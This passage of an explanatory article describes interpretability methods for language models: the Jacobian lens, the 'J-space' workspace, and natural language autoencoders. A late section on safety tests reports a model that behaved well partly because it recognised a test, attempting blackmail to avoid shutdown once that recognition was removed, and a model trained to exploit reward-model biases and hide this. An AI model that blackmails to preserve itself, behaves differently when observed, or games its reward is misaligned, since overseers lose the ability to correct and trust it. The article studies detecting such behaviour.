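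The researchers suggest that models may devote small groups of neurons to frequent tasks that need an exact answer. They didn't test this, and frequent tasks are also easier for the method to find. The other 90 per cent of prompts could also involve such groups, because the method assigns each neuron to just one community at a time and considers only the last token. It would therefore miss a mechanism like Haiku's plan for "rabbit", which the model forms at the newline and uses several words later.

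## Can a model's internal representations be translated into words?

Every language model turns a vector into words at its last layer, where it uses the unembedding matrix to score the possible next tokens. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same matrix to the residual stream at an earlier layer, skipping the layers in between. This gives a ranked list of words for any activation, without labels or training.

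### Why the logit lens fails in early layers

The shortcut works reasonably well in a model's last layers, because few blocks remain to change the residual stream. It is less reliable in earlier layers, which may encode a concept along a direction that later layers convert into a different one.

Suppose the rows of the unembedding matrix are (1, 0) for "spider" and (0, 1) for "general". A middle layer encodes a spider as (0, 2), and the remaining layers convert this into (2, 0). At the end of the model, "spider" has a logit of 2 and "general" has 0. The logit lens applies the same rows to the middle layer, which gives "spider" a logit of 0 and "general" a logit of 2.

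Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compared several lenses on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answer to one prompt was "red", and the unstated intermediate step was "Mars". The logit lens showed both words in later layers, but in the first 58 per cent of the model's depth it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea".

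An improved version, the tuned lens, uses a linear map for each layer, trained to make the readout match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. On the same prompt, its top word was "red" from 38 per cent of the model's depth onwards. "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks, because the lens had been trained to predict the final answer even from early layers.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee's team developed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates how an activation affects later outputs. The researchers run a prompt through the model. For the residual stream at layer ℓ and token t, they calculate how a small change in each number would change each number in the final layer, at that token and all later ones. These rates of change form a table called a Jacobian.

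They then average the tables over all these pairs of tokens and over 1,000 prompts, which gives one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

To read an activation h, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the model's usual last step:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

Here W_U is the unembedding matrix. In the spider example, J_ℓ swaps the two coordinates, so (0, 2) becomes (2, 0) and the lens shows "spider". The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves h unchanged.

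The averaging separates a concept from its use in one prompt. Suppose strengthening the representation of a spider raises the logit of "spider" by 1 in each of four prompts. One prompt asks about legs, and there it also raises "eight" by 2, so "eight" would come first in that prompt alone. On average across all four, "spider" rises by 1 and "eight" by only 0.5. The lens therefore picks out words that an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, now or later. The researchers call the corresponding concepts verbalizable.

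In tests on six kinds of prompt with known intermediate steps, the J-lens found those steps more reliably than the other two lenses on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was small on two. It was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which is acceptable in a tool for finding the steps before the answer.

The J-lens can only name concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", for example, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to put them together. In roughly the first third of the model's layers, the readouts are mostly meaningless. The researchers don't know whether those layers contain nothing that can be put into words or whether the average the lens uses is unreliable so far from the output.

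### The J-space

Each token has a J-lens vector at each layer, the direction that makes the model more likely to output that token. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, a weighted sum of enough J-lens vectors can usually produce any activation. The J-space is therefore limited to activations that can be built from only a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative weights.

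Suppose the limit is one vector, and the choices are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). The closest multiple of either vector to the activation (3, 1) is (3, 0). This is the activation's J-space component, and the remainder is (0, 1). A sparse autoencoder splits activations in a similar way, but it learns its dictionary in training, whereas the J-lens has one entry for each token in the vocabulary.

In Sonnet 4.5, the J-space had meaningful contents between about 38 and 92 per cent of the model's depth. About 25 J-lens vectors were typically active there, and they never explained more than 10 per cent of the variance in the activations beyond what random directions would explain. In later layers, the readout mostly showed the next token.

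Twenty-five vectors may represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were in the readout at any time. When it read a list of 80 words from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 appeared in the readout after it had read only the first few. The readout seems to have represented the category through its members.

The researchers compare the J-space to the global workspace in neuroscience. According to global workspace theory, specialised processes in the brain work separately and unconsciously, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that many of them can access.

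### Reports and deliberate control

In one experiment, the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the model answered, "Soccer" appeared strongly in the readout. They then measured how much of the "Soccer" and "Rugby" vectors the activation contained and swapped the two amounts, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. After this change, the model answered "Rugby".

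This result follows partly from the method, because J-lens vectors are by definition directions that affect what the model says. The researchers therefore built a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's response to "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average activation for other concepts. The J-space component held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance of these vectors. Swapping this component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder, scaled to the same size.

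They also told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its activations, and asked it to identify the thought. When they added the vector for "lightning" to the user's message, the model named lightning only at the point in its answer where it had to identify the thought. The vector therefore enabled the model to report the word without forcing it to say the word immediately.

To test deliberate control, the researchers told the model to copy "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on citrus fruits. Partway through "crookedly", "orange" topped the readout in several layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 instead, "nine" appeared in earlier layers and "seven" in later ones. The copied sentence showed no sign of either task.

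The subject appeared less often when the model was told to ignore it than when told to focus on it, but more often than when it wasn't mentioned. Merely mentioning a concept could have almost as strong an effect as telling the model to focus on it, so some of the apparent control may be a response to the word.

In another version, the researchers told the model not to think about a named thing. The word "damn" appeared in the readout in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 30 per cent for the base model, which had not yet been trained as a chatbot. They tentatively interpret this as the model monitoring its own failure, but they haven't shown that the failure, rather than the instruction itself, causes the word to appear.

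### Silent reasoning and reuse

To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider without naming it. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The lens also showed planned rhymes, as the attribution graphs in the previous section did. When the researchers replaced the planned word "fight" with "light", the model changed "the coming fight" to "the morning light", so the plan also affected the word before the rhyme.

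Across 50 such two-step questions, swapping the intermediate concept produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials with Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, and in 70 per cent with both Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals worked about 17 per cent earlier in depth than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the "spider" vector does not already contain some of the vector for "8". If it did, both swaps should work at the same depth.

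As in the experiment on reports, the researchers repeated the test with representations of the intermediate concept found without the lens. The J-space component accounted for roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the variance of these representations. The table compares the two experiments, which have different criteria for success.

| What the researchers swapped | Reports: new item among the top five answers | Reasoning: new answer in first place |
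|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space contents held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The last row suggests that the remainder has most of its effect by changing the J-space in later layers. This is the best evidence that the J-space does more than record the results of reasoning done elsewhere.

A shared workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The researchers tried such swaps with countries, months, animals and number words, using 16 kinds of question. The swaps succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them inside it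 along directions that don't match the single-token vectors.

### What the model can do without its J-space

Some uses of a concept don't depend on the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model's answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage.

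Line lengths gave a similar result. The model can break lines at the right width without any number appearing in the readout. When the researchers asked it how long a line was, numbers did appear, and replacing counts in the forties with counts in the sixties changed its answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement did not change where the model broke lines.

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each token across a range of layers. They kept the vector for any word already among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid blocking the answer directly.

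| Little or no loss | Performance well below that of an unaltered Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | Two-step reasoning |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Trivia questions |
| Classifying sentiment | Translation and summaries |
| Judging whether a sentence is acceptable | Analogies and a simple cipher |
| Finding the odd one out | Writing sonnets |

In the strongest version, performance on two-step reasoning fell almost to zero. Performance on maths problems fell much less if the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then contained the intermediate results.

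The researchers describe the tasks that a model can still do well without its J-space vectors as automatic and those it does worse as flexible. But most of the automatic tasks only require the model to choose or copy something, while the flexible ones mostly require it to produce its own answer. Removing vectors that promote words could be especially harmful to writing, even if the vectors for the most likely next tokens are kept. The researchers also suggest that "automatic" could simply mean not needing the J-space, which would make their claim about automatic tasks true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

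A training experiment provides different evidence. Researchers added a question to unfinished tasks, asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on its principles, and trained it only on the reflections. When they then tested it without asking for reflections, its average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 on a test of whether it would admit to having fabricated a software bug. Removing the J-lens vectors for words about ethics and reflection that training had made more active raised the score to 0.22, but had no effect on the original model. In a second test, the removal reversed only part of the improvement.

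### Outside assessments and consciousness

Dehaene and Naccache, in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. Both neuroscientists helped develop the workspace theory, so they have a stake in the result. They also discussed drafts with Anthropic, and Dehaene used Claude to help with the first version of the commentary.

Their exchanges led to additional experiments. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which they call ignition. They objected that the first draft had not shown this in Claude, so Gurnee's team gave the model mixtures of the embeddings for two countries. In early layers, the activations changed gradually with the proportions of the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the way through the layers, they switched sharply from representing one country to representing the other.

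Another test used passages that implied a concept, such as France, without naming it. The model was less likely to name the concept when its vector was removed from the later workspace layers. Removing the vector from the early workspace layers barely affected naming, but the model failed about five times as often when told to name something else. Dehaene and Naccache compare this to the prefrontal cortex's role in suppressing automatic responses.

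They also point out major differences between Claude and the brain. The brain's workspace depends on signals that circulate in loops, while a transformer processes each token in a single pass through its layers. The J-space also has no dedicated neurons, and Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiments on Claude because its weights aren't public, but Gurnee's team has released its code, and Neuronpedia hosts J-lens readouts for open models. To reproduce the main claims, researchers would need to repeat the swaps and removals as well as the readouts.

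Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues argue that the J-space has several functions of access consciousness, meaning that information is available for reasoning and report. They take no position on whether the model has subjective experience, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results don't show whether Claude feels anything. Dehaene and Naccache argue that if consciousness consists only of certain functions, Claude has many of the features that would indicate some degree of it, though they advise caution about comparisons with the human mind. The experiments don't test theories in which consciousness depends on biology or physical structure.

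### Natural language autoencoders

A J-lens readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an attempt to get whole sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two more copies of the model. The first, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a token embedding and writes a description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone.

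Both copies learn to minimize the squared difference between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor can learn this by ordinary training, with the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is text. In the open-model versions, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

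An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained it to produce summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text the original model had read up to that point. Its descriptions start out as guesses about the text, and nothing in the later training explicitly requires them to describe the original model's reasoning.

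The researchers measure accuracy as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

If the activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the average error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The summaries alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached 0.6 to 0.8. During training, the descriptions also became better at revealing known facts, such as a user's occupation when the text implied it. Some of these gains were small, such as the Opus 4.6 NLA's improvement from 83 to 86 per cent on one classification test.

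### Unspoken suspicions in safety tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In one scenario, an AI system with access to company email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the system down. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but the J-lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" at positions early in the prompt.

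When Gurnee's team removed the vectors for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent. The model then attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason for its good behaviour, though it still refused in most runs.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for similar suspicions in Opus 4.6. They had the NLA describe 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and flagged the response if any description mentioned a test. They flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. For comparison, they flagged two of 50 ordinary programming sessions (4 per cent), both of which were about designing evaluations.

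There is no direct way to check whether the model represented the situation as a test, so the researchers changed the conditions to see whether the measurements changed too. Steering the model towards recognising a test increased the number of flagged responses, while steering it away reduced the number. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic also tended to reduce it. These results support comparisons between conditions, but the percentages don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test. In the blackmail scenario, the NLA flagged fewer responses than the model's own words did, partly because a short remark can easily fall outside the 50 tokens examined.

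The researchers also tested NLAs on a version of Haiku 3.5 with a hidden goal. Its training included documents about a fictitious Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The model then learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents investigating the model could discover this with an NLA even without access to its training data, but SAEs did not reliably help them.

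It's less clear where the information in the NLA's descriptions came from. Both parts of the NLA began as copies of the altered model, so their own weights already contained information about the fictitious study. A description that names the study might therefore draw on the verbalizer's weights as well as on the activation. The activation does seem to matter, since NLAs trained on a later layer did not mention reward models.

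### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

NLA descriptions often contain invented details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description referred to a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text did not mention. Claims about the general subject were more often correct than names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, even though reconstruction improved.

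A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the three numbers in an activation represent Korean history, formal records and King Jungjong, and the activation is (4, 3, 0). The reconstructor turns two possible descriptions into these vectors:

| Description | Rebuilt activation | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| "A text about Korean history" | (4, 0, 0) | 9 |
| "A formal Korean record that mentions King Jungjong" | (4, 3, 1) | 1 |

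The second description is false because the text doesn't mention the king, but training favours it because it conveys more of the activation. "A formal Korean record" would be true and more accurate, but training can only reward descriptions the verbalizer writes.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether they could use the reconstructor to identify false claims. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened it more than deleting a false one, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims.

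In early runs without the training on summaries, some descriptions turned into gibberish while the FVE kept rising, so the two copies had evidently developed a private code. The researchers found little sign of this in the finished NLAs. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the FVE only slightly, which means that most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words. The descriptions could still include false details.

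A reconstruction can also capture most of an activation's variance and still omit the part that most affects what the model reports. In the J-lens experiments, a component with less than a tenth of a concept's variance produced most of the concept's effect on the model's reports. An NLA with an FVE of 0.8 could in principle miss such a component entirely.

Invented claims about the text are easy to check, because the researchers have the text. Claims about what the model is planning or suspects need a separate experiment. For the rhyme about the starving rabbit, the NLA's description of Opus 4.6's activations at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description and had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations. Adding the difference between the two sets of activations to the model's own changed the rhyme as intended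 about half the time. This supports the claim that the model had planned the rhyme, but not the description's other claims. The description also quoted a line that was not in the prompt.

Descriptions can be useful even before anyone has confirmed them. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found prompts that had been translated into English but whose answers were still in the original language.
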